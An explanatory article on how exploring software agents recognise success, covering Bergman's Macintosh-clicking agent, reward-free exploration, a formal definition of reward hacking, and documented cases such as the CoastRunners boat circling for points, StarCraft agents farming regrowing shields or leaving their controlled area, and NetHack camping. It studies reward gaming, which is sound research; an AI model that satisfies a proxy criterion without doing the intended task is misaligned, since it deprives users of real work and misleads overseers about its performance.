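# How exploring software agents recognise success, and what happens when the criterion is wrong

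## What can a program learn by acting at random?

An exploring software agent is a program that finds out what its actions do by trying them. It acts, records what changed, and uses the record to decide what to do later. Researchers have built such agents for simulated mazes, games and desktop software. Besides learning what its actions do, each one needs a test that picks out the few effects worth having, because nearly every action on a computer has some effect. If the designer writes that test badly, the agent can pass it by doing something worthless. For example, an agent that scores points for changing the screen can earn them by opening window after window.

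Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For example, a program might operate a desktop computer for a user who wants this month's sales report, with correct figures, in a shared folder. The program is the *agent*, which observes a situation, acts, and observes what follows. The *state* is the agent's description of the situation, such as a list of the windows on the screen and which one is in front. Anything missing from that description, such as the contents of a closed file, is not part of the state. An *action* is something the agent does, such as clicking a button. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and it can be as simple as "click on something at random".

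The *reward* is a number, such as one point when a file arrives in the folder, and training pushes the agent to maximise the total over time. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the program computes from its own experience, such as a point for every screen it has not met before, rather than from success at a task set from outside. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, takes this distinction from psychology, where people do some things for a prize and others for their own sake. He argues that the same learning algorithms can serve both cases, because only the source of the number differs. He also points out that the standard theory takes the existence of a reward "as a given", and that any bounded function from states to numbers makes a well-posed problem. That abstraction has let the same algorithms work in very different settings, but it leaves it entirely to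 the designer to determine whether the number tracks anything they care about.

The *intended goal* is what the user wanted, a correct report in the folder. The *success criterion* is the test that decides whether an outcome counts as an achievement. It may be a formula, a program or a judge; here it might be a short script that checks whether the folder contains a file named "report". A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward the designer uses in place of the intended goal, such as one point per file saved. An agent that saves an empty file named "report" passes the script's check, but the user still has no correct report. Researchers call it *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, when an agent satisfies the stated criterion without achieving the intended goal.

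### An agent in front of a Macintosh

In her Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Learning Models of Environments with Manifest Causal Structure*, Bergman (1995) placed an agent with no reward and no prior knowledge in front of a simplified Macintosh screen. The agent could click on any object it saw, but it could not drag or double-click. It received the screen as a list of rectangles rather than pixels, along with five relations: whether a rectangle is visible, what type of icon marks it, whether it overlaps another rectangle, and how two rectangles line up horizontally and vertically. The agent started with no notion of a window, so a title bar was just another rectangle to it, near some others. With two windows, the screen could yield as many as 420 such facts at once.

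Bergman chose the Macintosh because the causes of a change are nearly always visible on the screen before the change happens. She calls this "manifest causal structure" in her title. But a large window may completely hide a small one, which then appears without warning when the large one closes.

The agent stored its knowledge as rules, each with a precondition, an action and a postcondition. If the precondition holds and the agent takes the action, the postcondition will hold next. To see how the agent learns these rules, suppose Window 2 partly covers Window 1. The agent saves its current perceptions, including that Window 2 overlaps Window 1. It then picks one of the available clicks at random, each with equal probability, and happens to click in Window 1. Before looking at the result, the agent predicts the next screen from its existing rules. Bergman used these predictions to score the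 model, not to teach it. The operating system brings Window 1 to the front, as it would for any user. The agent compares the new screen with the saved one and finds that the overlap has reversed and that Window 1 has gained a close box. If no existing rule explains these changes, the agent creates new ones.

The action and the postcondition of a new rule are easy to fill in, since they are the click just made and one of the changed facts. The precondition is a guess. Even if a rule may have at most two preconditions, 420 facts allow 88,411 candidates for a single change, far too many to test each time. So the agent typically creates between one and ten rules per event. It tries rules with no precondition before rules with one, and rules with one before rules with two. It also favours the earlier value of the same relation on the same objects, which for a changed overlap means looking at the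 previous overlap. In the example this soon produces the right rule:

Window 2 overlaps Window 1 → click in Window 1 → Window 1 overlaps Window 2

Most guesses are wrong, so the agent tests each new rule before accepting it. Hidden windows can make even a good rule fail, so the agent can't simply delete a rule the first time it fails, as it could in a fully predictable world. Bergman instead used the sequential ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1947. Each time a rule applies, the agent compares the number of failures so far with the number of times the rule has applied. It deletes the rule if there are many failures, accepts it if there are very few, and otherwise waits for more evidence. Among Bergman's example settings, a failure rate of 5 per cent is acceptable and one of 10 per cent is not. If we also allow a 1 per cent chance of error in either direction, a rule that always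 fails is deleted after seven occasions, while one that never fails is accepted after 85.

The agent keeps testing the rules it has accepted and tolerates less error over time. Bergman proves that it then misjudges rules only a finite number of times, and that its rules come to predict as well as the complete set of reliable ones. The proof requires every reliable rule to come up infinitely often and every unreliable one to fail infinitely often. Random clicking in a finite environment meets that condition, which is a better reason to use it than its simplicity. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

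On a Quadra 610, a slow machine for such research even then, 150,000 clicks devoted to the visibility relation took about six hours. Late in learning, the agent made about 0.8 prediction errors per click on that relation, compared with about 3.5 for an agent with no rules that always predicted no change. Bergman attributes the errors that remained at the end to events that the agent could not have predicted from the screen. The comparison is fair, but the baseline is weak. Both agents also worked with the same two windows throughout, and a rule about Window 1 would not help the agent with a window it had never encountered, such as Window 4.

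In a later stage of learning, the agent compared similar rules and replaced the names of particular objects with variables. This produced general rules, such as that a rectangle lying under another comes to the front when clicked. The agent also grouped facts that always occur together into new concepts. Bergman labelled one of these "active" because it corresponds to what people call the active window. The model was also large, with close to 2,000 valid rules about specific objects for a relation such as overlap.

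### Knowing an effect and recognising an achievement

The agent had no task. In Bergman's words, "the goal of building an accurate world model is its only motivation". Progress meant better prediction, so a click that closed a window was as good as one that opened a window, provided that the rules predicted both. Each rule specifies the conditions beforehand, the action and the result, but not whether the result is worth having. When a change was unexplained, the agent wrote new rules, and it stored especially puzzling events as "mysteries" to work on again later. Surprise did not affect where it clicked, however, and the clicks stayed random. Turning surprise or novelty into a reward is a further step.

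The agent had no goal until Bergman gave it one to test whether the model was useful for more than prediction. The goal was for Window 1 to overlap Window 2. At the start, Window 1 was active and contained a button that opens Window 2. The agent searched backwards from the goal and found a rule that clicking the interior of Window 1 produces the overlap, provided that this interior does not yet overlap Window 2. It made that condition a sub-goal and found another rule that clicking the button achieves it. The agent then reached the goal in two clicks. The button rule had predicted correctly 35 times out of 36, and the other rule three times out of three. This is thin evidence for planning in general, and Bergman claims only that the model can be used to reach goals.

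The episode separates knowing an effect, which means being able to predict what will follow a click, from recognising an achievement, which also requires a test for it. The agent already had the rules for producing the overlap before anyone asked for it, and it must have produced the same arrangement many times in its 150,000 or so random clicks. None of those occasions counted as a success, because nothing in the agent distinguished that arrangement from any other. That changed when the agent had a test, "Window 1 overlaps Window 2", that it could apply to a state and get a yes or a no. Improving the accuracy of the agent's rules would never have produced such a test.

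In this small case the test matches the intended goal, because the experimenter wanted only the overlap. For the sales report, five relations on rectangles can express that a window is open or lies in front, but not that the figures in it are correct. Any success criterion built from those relations would therefore have to be a proxy for the intended goal.

Bergman left goals out deliberately, and she gives a good reason. An agent can learn a direct mapping from states to actions, which specifies what to do for one assumed goal, or a mapping from states and actions to next states, which predicts what would happen. She imagines a secretary robot that has learned the digits to dial for a certain client. If the client's number changes, a robot with only the first kind of mapping must learn the whole procedure again, while a robot with the second kind keeps its knowledge of telephones and replaces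 the number. Planning is slower with the second kind. The same robot appears in a fictional letter at the opening of the thesis, in which a technician lets it experiment "almost at random" for a day and only afterwards gives it tasks and reinforces good performance, so the criterion for success still comes from the technician.

### The odds of finishing a task by chance

Random clicking worked well for Bergman's agent because each rule concerns a single click whose result shows at once. Clicking at random until the success criterion is met, without a model, is less likely to work for a task, which usually needs several correct clicks in a row. The chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances for each click.

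Suppose the screen offers 20 possible clicks at every step, and exactly one sequence of six clicks saves the report. The chance of the right first click is 1 in 20, the chance that the first two are both right is 1 in 400, and for all six it is

(1/20)⁶ = 1/64,000,000.

An agent that starts over after each attempt would need an average of 64 million attempts, or 384 million clicks, to succeed once. At about seven clicks a second, the pace of the Macintosh experiment, that would take about 640 days. If the task required a seventh click, the average would rise to 1.28 billion attempts.

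Real software is often easier than this. If a thousand different sequences lead to the same result, the odds improve to 1 in 64,000. If wrong clicks do no harm and every correct step stays done, the agent needs on average 20 clicks per step, or 120 in all. Software can also be harder, since a stray click may close the document and destroy the work. Whether the agent needs 120 clicks or 384 million therefore depends mostly on whether partial progress survives. Random clicking can plausibly reach a two-click goal, such as the overlapping windows, under any of these assumptions, which is another reason not to read too much into that result.

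A reward given only at the end of a task does not make the first success more likely. As Barto notes, a reward of zero adds nothing to the total, and an agent that earns its only point when the report is saved gets zero whether it stops one click short or only clicks on the background. Bergman approached a related problem through learning rules. She imagined ten windows, each of which can be opened only by a button in the one before. An agent that clicks at random will rarely see the tenth. She proposed that the agent replay the rare event from memory and try again to explain it. Replay lets the agent learn more from a visit to the tenth window, but the agent still has to get there first.

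### Exploring first and naming the reward afterwards

If random actions won't reach the distant states, the agent has to aim for them. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can do this before it knows what task it will be given. In the first phase, exploration, the agent runs through many fixed-length episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the second phase, planning, it receives a reward function and can no longer interact with the environment. It must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within a small margin, ε, of the best possible.

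The algorithm explores systematically. For every state and every step of an episode, it sets a temporary reward of one for being in that state at that step and zero for everything else. An existing reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns policies that reach the state as often as possible. On arrival, the agent chooses its action at random so that every action gets tried there. On a desktop, this would mean practising how to open the save dialog, trying all its buttons, and then doing the same for the print dialog and every other state. After this practice, the agent draws policies at random from those it has collected, runs them, and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. These frequencies are its model, which it uses as Bergman's agent used the rules.

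Some states are almost impossible for the agent to reach. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore them, because a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes can add almost nothing to any policy's expected reward. They prove that the agent's records of the remaining states are enough to find near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions, with no further data.

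Preparing for every possible reward takes more episodes than learning with a reward known in advance. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, the number of episodes needed with a known reward grows in proportion to SAH²/ε². Without one, it grows at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², and the algorithm comes close to that bound apart from a higher power of H. The extra factor of S arises because an agent with a known reward only has to find out which actions lead to high reward, while an agent preparing for every reward has to learn in detail where each action leads. With a thousand states, the second agent needs roughly a thousand times as many episodes.

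*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how later algorithms reduced the dependence on H, partly by no longer learning to reach one state at a time. Their bounds still contained S squared. The paper also describes an intermediate case in which the agent has to be ready for only N reward functions. The bound then contains S times the logarithm of N instead of S squared. With a thousand candidate rewards, that logarithm is about seven, so even a rough idea of what may later count as success can greatly reduce the exploration needed.

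None of these counts transfers easily to a real screen. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. Bergman's agent handled hundreds of facts because its rules include only the few that matter for each change and never list whole states. Researchers have also extended the reward-free approach to environments too large for a table of states. In one extension, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the algorithm computes its own "exploration-driven reward" in every round. The name "reward-free" is thus a little misleading, because the algorithm uses an intrinsic reward and lacks only an external one.

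The agent still needs a reward from outside, but only later, and the delay is useful. Jin and colleagues observe that designers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error. With good records of the agent's exploration, designers can revise the function as often as they like without making the agent explore again. A designer who notices many empty files in the shared folder could rewrite the criterion the same afternoon, as long as the recorded states include the files' contents.

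The mathematical guarantee applies to whatever reward function the planner is given, and Jin and colleagues explicitly allow for one designed by an adversary. Suppose a designer who wants a sales report gives one point for every step at which a file named "report" exists. The planner will return a nearly optimal policy for making such a file exist as early as possible, and creating an empty file takes less time than writing a sales report. Thorough exploration doesn't prevent this, and it makes the agent's records more likely to contain the shortcut already.

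## Why would an agent rewarded for effects open many windows?

A program that can't recognise a good report can still measure how much the screen changes, so a designer may be tempted to reward change instead. The following example shows the result, using invented numbers small enough to check by hand.

The agent has 60 actions, and it can use each one to open a window or to advance a report. A report takes six actions, the last of which saves it. The designer wants reports, so the true reward is one point per saved report, and the agent can earn at most ten. Criterion A, which the designer uses instead, ignores reports and gives 1 point for a large change of the screen and 0.1 for a small one. A new window is a large change. The first five steps of a report, such as typing a figure into a cell, are small changes, and the sixth is a large one because saving closes the document. A report therefore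 earns 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5 points, so the agent earns 15 points for ten reports and 60 for sixty windows.

An agent that saves k reports and spends its other actions on windows earns

1.5k + (60 − 6k) = 60 − 4.5k,

so every report costs it 4.5 points. Criterion B pays one point for each window open at the end. Since a saved report leaves no window behind, the total is 60 − 6k, and ten reports earn nothing.

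Criterion A rewards events, while criterion B rewards a final state. If closing a window also counts as a large change, an agent under criterion A can earn the full 60 points by opening and closing the same window thirty times. The window is closed at the end, so a designer who checks only the final screen might not notice what the agent did.

### How trial and error arrives at the windows

Suppose the agent begins by clicking at random among 20 options, of which one opens a window, one advances the report and 18 do nothing. Suppose also that wrong clicks don't undo progress on the report. In an episode of 60 clicks, the agent opens three windows and advances the report by three steps on average. It opens at least one window in about 95 per cent of episodes, but it reaches the sixth step of the report, the only one that earns a full point, in 8 per cent.

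A common kind of learning algorithm estimates the reward that follows each click, and after every click it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it observed. If it moves a tenth of the way, the first new window raises the estimate for that click from 0 to 0.1, while the first step of a report raises its estimate only to 0.01. The agent then favours the click with the higher estimate, so it opens more windows in the next episode. This confirms the estimate and leaves the agent fewer actions in which to reach the end of a report by chance.

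An agent that opens a window always gets the reward on the first click, and no later mistake can cancel it. With a report, the agent earns two-thirds of the points on the sixth click. If the episode ends after the fifth, or a stray click closes the document, the agent has earned half a point for five actions.

Under criterion A, a report earns 0.25 points per action and a window earns 1, so impatience doesn't explain why the agent opens windows. As with the empty file named "report", a better learner would only reach the trivial outcome sooner.

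At no stage does anything measure the report's value to the user. When the agent saves one, the criterion registers a large change and adds a point, exactly as it would for an empty window. Reports would become the better choice only if the saving click paid more than 5.5 points, and the criterion can't pay that for saving alone unless it can tell saving from other large changes. (A novelty bonus that shrank with each similar window would weaken the attraction, but it would not measure the report's value either.)

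### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π. Two reward functions, with totals J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

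In the desktop example, let π save ten reports and let π′ open sixty windows. Moving from π to π′ raises the total from 15 to 60 under criterion A and from 0 to 60 under criterion B. The true reward falls from 10 to 0, so both criteria are hackable.

Some imperfect proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. No choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. It isn't obvious at a glance that ignoring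 one room is harmless here but ignoring two is not.

Even the first proxy, which was unhackable, becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Call a reward trivial if it gives every available policy the same total. If the true reward is non-trivial, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the set of available policies contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy together with every slight adjustment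 of its action probabilities. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore sets the rate at which one action can replace another without changing the total. If the proxy and the true reward set different rates, some small change in how often the policy takes each action raises one total and lowers the other. The agent can make that change if all small changes are available to it.

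Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, even though a competent agent will not end up with the others, because the set of near-optimal policies also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies that are nearly deterministic and explore only occasionally.

The conclusion changes if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. The eleven desktop policies that save between zero and ten reports and otherwise open windows violate this condition, because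 each additional report replaces six window clicks with the same six report clicks. Any reward based on those clicks must therefore rise steadily with the number of reports, fall steadily, or stay the same, so these policies allow no unhackable proxy beyond the trivial and equivalent ones.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, such as their example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nobody needs to guard against that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition more narrowly in a result that covers only two policies, a reference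 policy and the one that is optimal for the current proxy. This is closer to the practical question of whether training on the proxy has made matters worse.

A hackable proxy also doesn't always produce a bad result. If the desktop allows at most 20 windows and closing one earns nothing, criterion A is still hackable, because opening 20 windows and saving no reports scores 20 points, while saving ten reports scores 15. But the best policy is now to open 20 windows and use the remaining 40 actions to save six reports, with four actions left over. The criterion hasn't changed, and the user gets six reports because the agent can't open any more windows.

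### Three renewable sources of reward

The supply did not run out in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

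The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, hitting them each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than the agent could have got by completing the course normally. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or describe the human players, so the 20 per cent figure is best read as a sign that circling scored higher than racing, not as a precise measurement.

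OpenAI does not report testing any fix. It proposes letting the agent imitate human players, adding human judgements of whole episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, though it warns that this inference could also go wrong. DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps, and observes that they changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Shaping rewards of a particular mathematical form avoid this effect.

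Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw attention to the course in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes. The boat would probably not have circled for ever without the lagoon, or if the targets had been elsewhere. Rewarding a player for items along a path seems sensible only if the items do not reappear. This fits the formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable only relative to a particular environment, so nobody can certify the rule "points for targets" without checking where the targets are.

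The second case comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and the game's own program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as often as possible. Because wins are rare at first, the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units. Units of the Protoss faction have shields that an attacker must remove before it can harm them, and the shields grow back if nobody attacks for a while.

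In a first-hand account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Samvelyan describes how agents that could destroy a Protoss unit instead let its shields recover, attacked again, and repeated the cycle. This can increase their reward. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health. Destroying it at once yields 150 points of damage. Each time the agents let the shield recover and remove it again, they add 50, and they can still collect the remaining damage and the bonus for the kill afterwards, if time allows. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat, but the agents keep the reward for damage already dealt.

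Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the exploit, but don't explain how. The original benchmark also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Regrown shields earn nothing under this reward, but it gives the agents far less to learn from. A trace of the problem seems to have survived. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that the original's rewards are scaled to add up to at most 20 per battle, but may exceed that because health and shields regenerate.

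A similar-looking failure in the same benchmark had a different cause. In a battle called "corridor", six units face 24 and need to retreat to a narrow passage before they fight. Samvelyan and colleagues found that all three learning methods they tested got stuck "merely damaging the enemy units for reward" and hardly ever won. They attribute this to a lack of directed exploration, since the agents had rarely experienced the better strategy. Better exploration could help such an agent, but it would not have helped the boat in CoastRunners, because going round the lagoon scored more than finishing.

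The third case involves NetHack, a text-based game in which the player must descend through some 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, or "ascend". *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked programs by how many times they ascended, then by median in-game score. No program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. Players score points by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. A high score usually accompanies good play, and winning human runs average 6.98 million points, but a player can ascend with as few as 12,200. Some experts try to win with the lowest score they can, which is a real example of the low-proxy, high-value behaviour that the formal definition also counts.

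Several entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, where monsters are weaker and new ones keep arriving, so a character can go on earning points without facing deeper dangers. The rules made this more attractive, because the organisers rotated the type of character and a median depends heavily on how the weaker types do. Some programs also ended an episode once it had passed a certain score. Food, unlike monsters, was not replenished, and Hambro and colleagues think that staying near the surface contributed to the many deaths from starvation. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's result.

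The competition report supports a weaker claim than Dharna and colleagues' statement that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp in this way. The top three entries overall consisted of hand-written rules, and the best entry in the neural network category was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring the dungeon. The hybrid was also one of two neural entries whose records indicate that they stayed on the first level. Because people wrote its exploration rules, the decision to stay there more plausibly came from the team than from training. The case still shows that the score rewarded camping, but it is weaker evidence than the other two cases that a learning algorithm will find such a policy on its own.

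The earlier paper *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the competition, questions whether the in-game score is enough to train an agent to win. Yet agents trained on that score did go down the dungeon, reaching level 5.4 on average when they played a monk, one of the stronger characters. With the same score, agents descended in one setting and camped in another.

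For future contests, Hambro and colleagues suggest ranking programs by the achievements they reach along the way. Some researchers have since changed how they measure results while still training on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, adds a separate measure of progress because the score doesn't always track progress towards winning. Researchers can use this measure to see when an agent is camping, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop.

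### Is the flaw in the reward or in the environment?

In all three cases, the rules of the game allowed the rewarded behaviour, such as the boat's circling and the units' waiting. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing, from one in which the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent earn it in an unintended way. A designer would normally correct the first by changing the reward and the second by repairing the environment.

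StarCraft II also had a flawed environment. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls early experiments without any reward for damage. Rewards rose during training, and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The agents had in fact learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in program, a fairly competent player, then took over their units. The agents were rewarded for victory itself rather than a proxy, but the researchers had not specified that the agents must learn to win by themselves. They fixed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer intervened.

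The desktop can fail in the same way. Suppose the criterion correctly checks for an accurate report in the shared folder, but the test machine still has an old script that produces the report whenever somebody logs out. An agent that logs out immediately passes the check. By contrast, an agent rewarded for effects can earn reward by opening sixty windows even if the desktop has no bugs to fix.

The distinction between the two is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. If the StarCraft researchers had left the boundary alone and deducted points for crossing it, the same behaviour would have looked like a fault in the reward. The formal definition doesn't separate them either. If the true reward counts only victories that the agents win under their own control, a reward for any victory is a hackable proxy. The distinction is mainly useful for deciding what to repair. Removing the old script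 closes that shortcut under any criterion the designer later tries, while a new criterion for reports leaves the script in place.

Agents that plan with a learned model can also fail because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper shows that every such reversal can be restated as a hackable pair of rewards, although not every hackable pair corresponds to a fault in a model. When the list of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy reward exists in all but degenerate cases, but there is no such guarantee for models. Dharna and colleagues describe how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, but these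 exploited errors in the network and would have failed in the real game.

### Does "gaming" imply that the agent knew better?

The definition of hackability compares the totals of two policies under two rewards. It doesn't involve an agent, or any beliefs or intentions, so a pair of rewards can be hackable before anyone has trained anything. In ordinary speech, by contrast, a person who games a rule knows what the rule is for.

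The boat agent received images and a score, and only the researchers knew that it was supposed to finish the race. The StarCraft units had no information from which to infer that prolonging a fight was unwelcome. As Dharna and colleagues put it in discussing NetHack, the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The term "specification gaming" is convenient for the outcome but misleading about the agents' motives. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because an agent that has only ever received a score can't be more faithful to an intention that the score leaves out.

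Entrants in the NetHack competition knew that the aim was to ascend, because the organisers had told them. Some still wrote programs that stayed near the surface, because the median score would decide the prizes. Their choice fits the ordinary sense of "gaming" well. A program's behaviour would fit it only if the program represented the intended goal and pursued the score anyway. The desktop agent has no such representation. Its state may include every window on the screen, but neither its state nor its reward contains anything about what the user wanted.

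## Can novelty, surprise or learning progress stand in for success?

The desktop agent received as much reward for the sixtieth window as for the first. An obvious repair is to give less reward for anything the agent has met before, and since about 1990 researchers have devised a family of intrinsic rewards that do roughly this. In most of this work, the intrinsic reward supplements a task reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) describes the agent as maximising e + βi, where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight. The intrinsic reward then only has to lead the agent to its first success, because the task reward takes over from there. Without a task reward, i has to serve as the only measure of what is worth doing, which is a much harder requirement to meet.

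### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state. On the nth visit the agent receives

1/√n,

which is 1 point the first time, 0.71 the second time and 0.1 the hundredth. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also mention a steeper version, 1/n. Under either formula the agent earns most by spreading its visits over many states.

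Whether this helps on the desktop depends on what the state records. The agent has 60 actions, and a report takes six of them. Suppose first that the state includes the number of open windows. Every new window then leads to a state the agent has never visited, so sixty windows earn 60 points. Ten reports take the agent through the same six states ten times each, which earns

6 × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√10) ≈ 30.1.

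Opening windows still earns more. Suppose instead that the state records only that a new window is in front, not how many lie behind it. All sixty openings then lead to the same state and earn 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√60 ≈ 14.1, while the reports earn 30.1 as before. The reports now earn more because the description of the state has changed, although the formula is the same.

| What the state records | Sixty windows | Ten reports | Sixty clicks on the background |
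|---|---|---|---|
| Number of open windows; step of the report | 60 | 30.1 | 14.1 |
| Whether a new window is in front; step of the report | 14.1 | 30.1 | 14.1 |
| The same, plus the time in seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last row shows that a state description can easily go wrong in the opposite way. If the state includes a clock, every moment counts as new, so the agent gets the full novelty reward even when it clicks on nothing.

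Even the second description doesn't measure the value of a report. Reports outscore windows under it because the route to a saved file passes through six different states. An agent that opened six menus in rotation would also earn 30.1 points, and one that visited sixty different settings pages would earn 60. The best mixture of reports and windows is nine reports and six windows, for about 31.9 points, because the first few windows are novel too. The user would hardly mind that mixture. But by leaving the number of windows out of the description, the designer has already decided that opening a second window is not an achievement, a judgement that a success criterion would otherwise make.

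The bonus also shrinks with repetition. If the counts carry over from one episode to the next, sixty windows under the first description earn 60 points in the first episode, 42.4 in the second, 34.6 in the third and 30.0 in the fourth. Reports, which the agent has not yet tried, would earn 30.1 in the fourth episode, so the agent does better to switch to them until their bonus shrinks too. This helps exploration because the agent keeps trying different things. But it makes the bonus a poor measure of success, because a user who needs a report every month values the twelfth as much as the first, while the bonus for a twelfth visit is only 0.29.

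A real screen rarely looks exactly the same twice, so most counts would never get past one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*. The agent trains a model that assigns a probability to every screen, and checks how much the probability of a screen rises when the model sees it once more. If it rises from p to p′, the pseudo-count is about

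1 / (p′/p − 1).

If a screen's probability rises by a tenth, it counts as if the agent had been there ten times, even if the agent has only seen similar screens. A suitable model would treat the sixtieth window as much the same as the fifty-ninth. However, what counts as the same now depends on a trained model instead of the designer's list of facts, and is therefore harder to inspect.

### Paying for surprise

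An alternative to counting visits is to have the agent predict what its next action will do and reward it for being wrong. The idea is that predictions are worst where the agent has least experience, so a large error marks a place worth visiting. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates the first agent of this kind to 1990.

Predicting every pixel of an image works badly, because much of what moves in an image is irrelevant. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze. An agent can never predict each leaf, so it would stay interested in them for ever. Their agent predicts a short numerical summary of the next image instead. Its intrinsic reward is

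(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ(s′) is the summary of the next state s′, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that summary, and η sets the scale. The summary comes from a neural network that learns to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Moving leaves don't help with that, so the network has no reason to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, with a reward only for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away by the shortest route, the agent with the bonus learned to find the vest in every run, and an agent without the bonus never did. When they replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise, their agent still succeeded, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. From 350 steps away, only their agent succeeded, in two-thirds of its runs. The gap between the methods is large,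 but they ran each one only three times, so the exact fractions are unreliable.

With no task reward, the same kind of agent crossed about 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It avoided or killed enemies, presumably because dying returned it to scenery it could already predict. It couldn't get past a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Surprise can't guide an agent towards a place it has never reached, so this agent got further into the level than one that clicks at random but had the same difficulty with long sequences.

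In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues extended the test to 54 environments. They removed the game score from training and hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn a lot about the task from that signal alone. On 48 Atari games, agents trained only on prediction error scored more points than a random agent in 70 or 75 per cent of the games, depending on how they summarised the images. In Breakout, for example, a player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall. The broken wall is harder to predict than the intact one, and losing restores the intact one, so an agent that seeks surprise keeps playing and scores.

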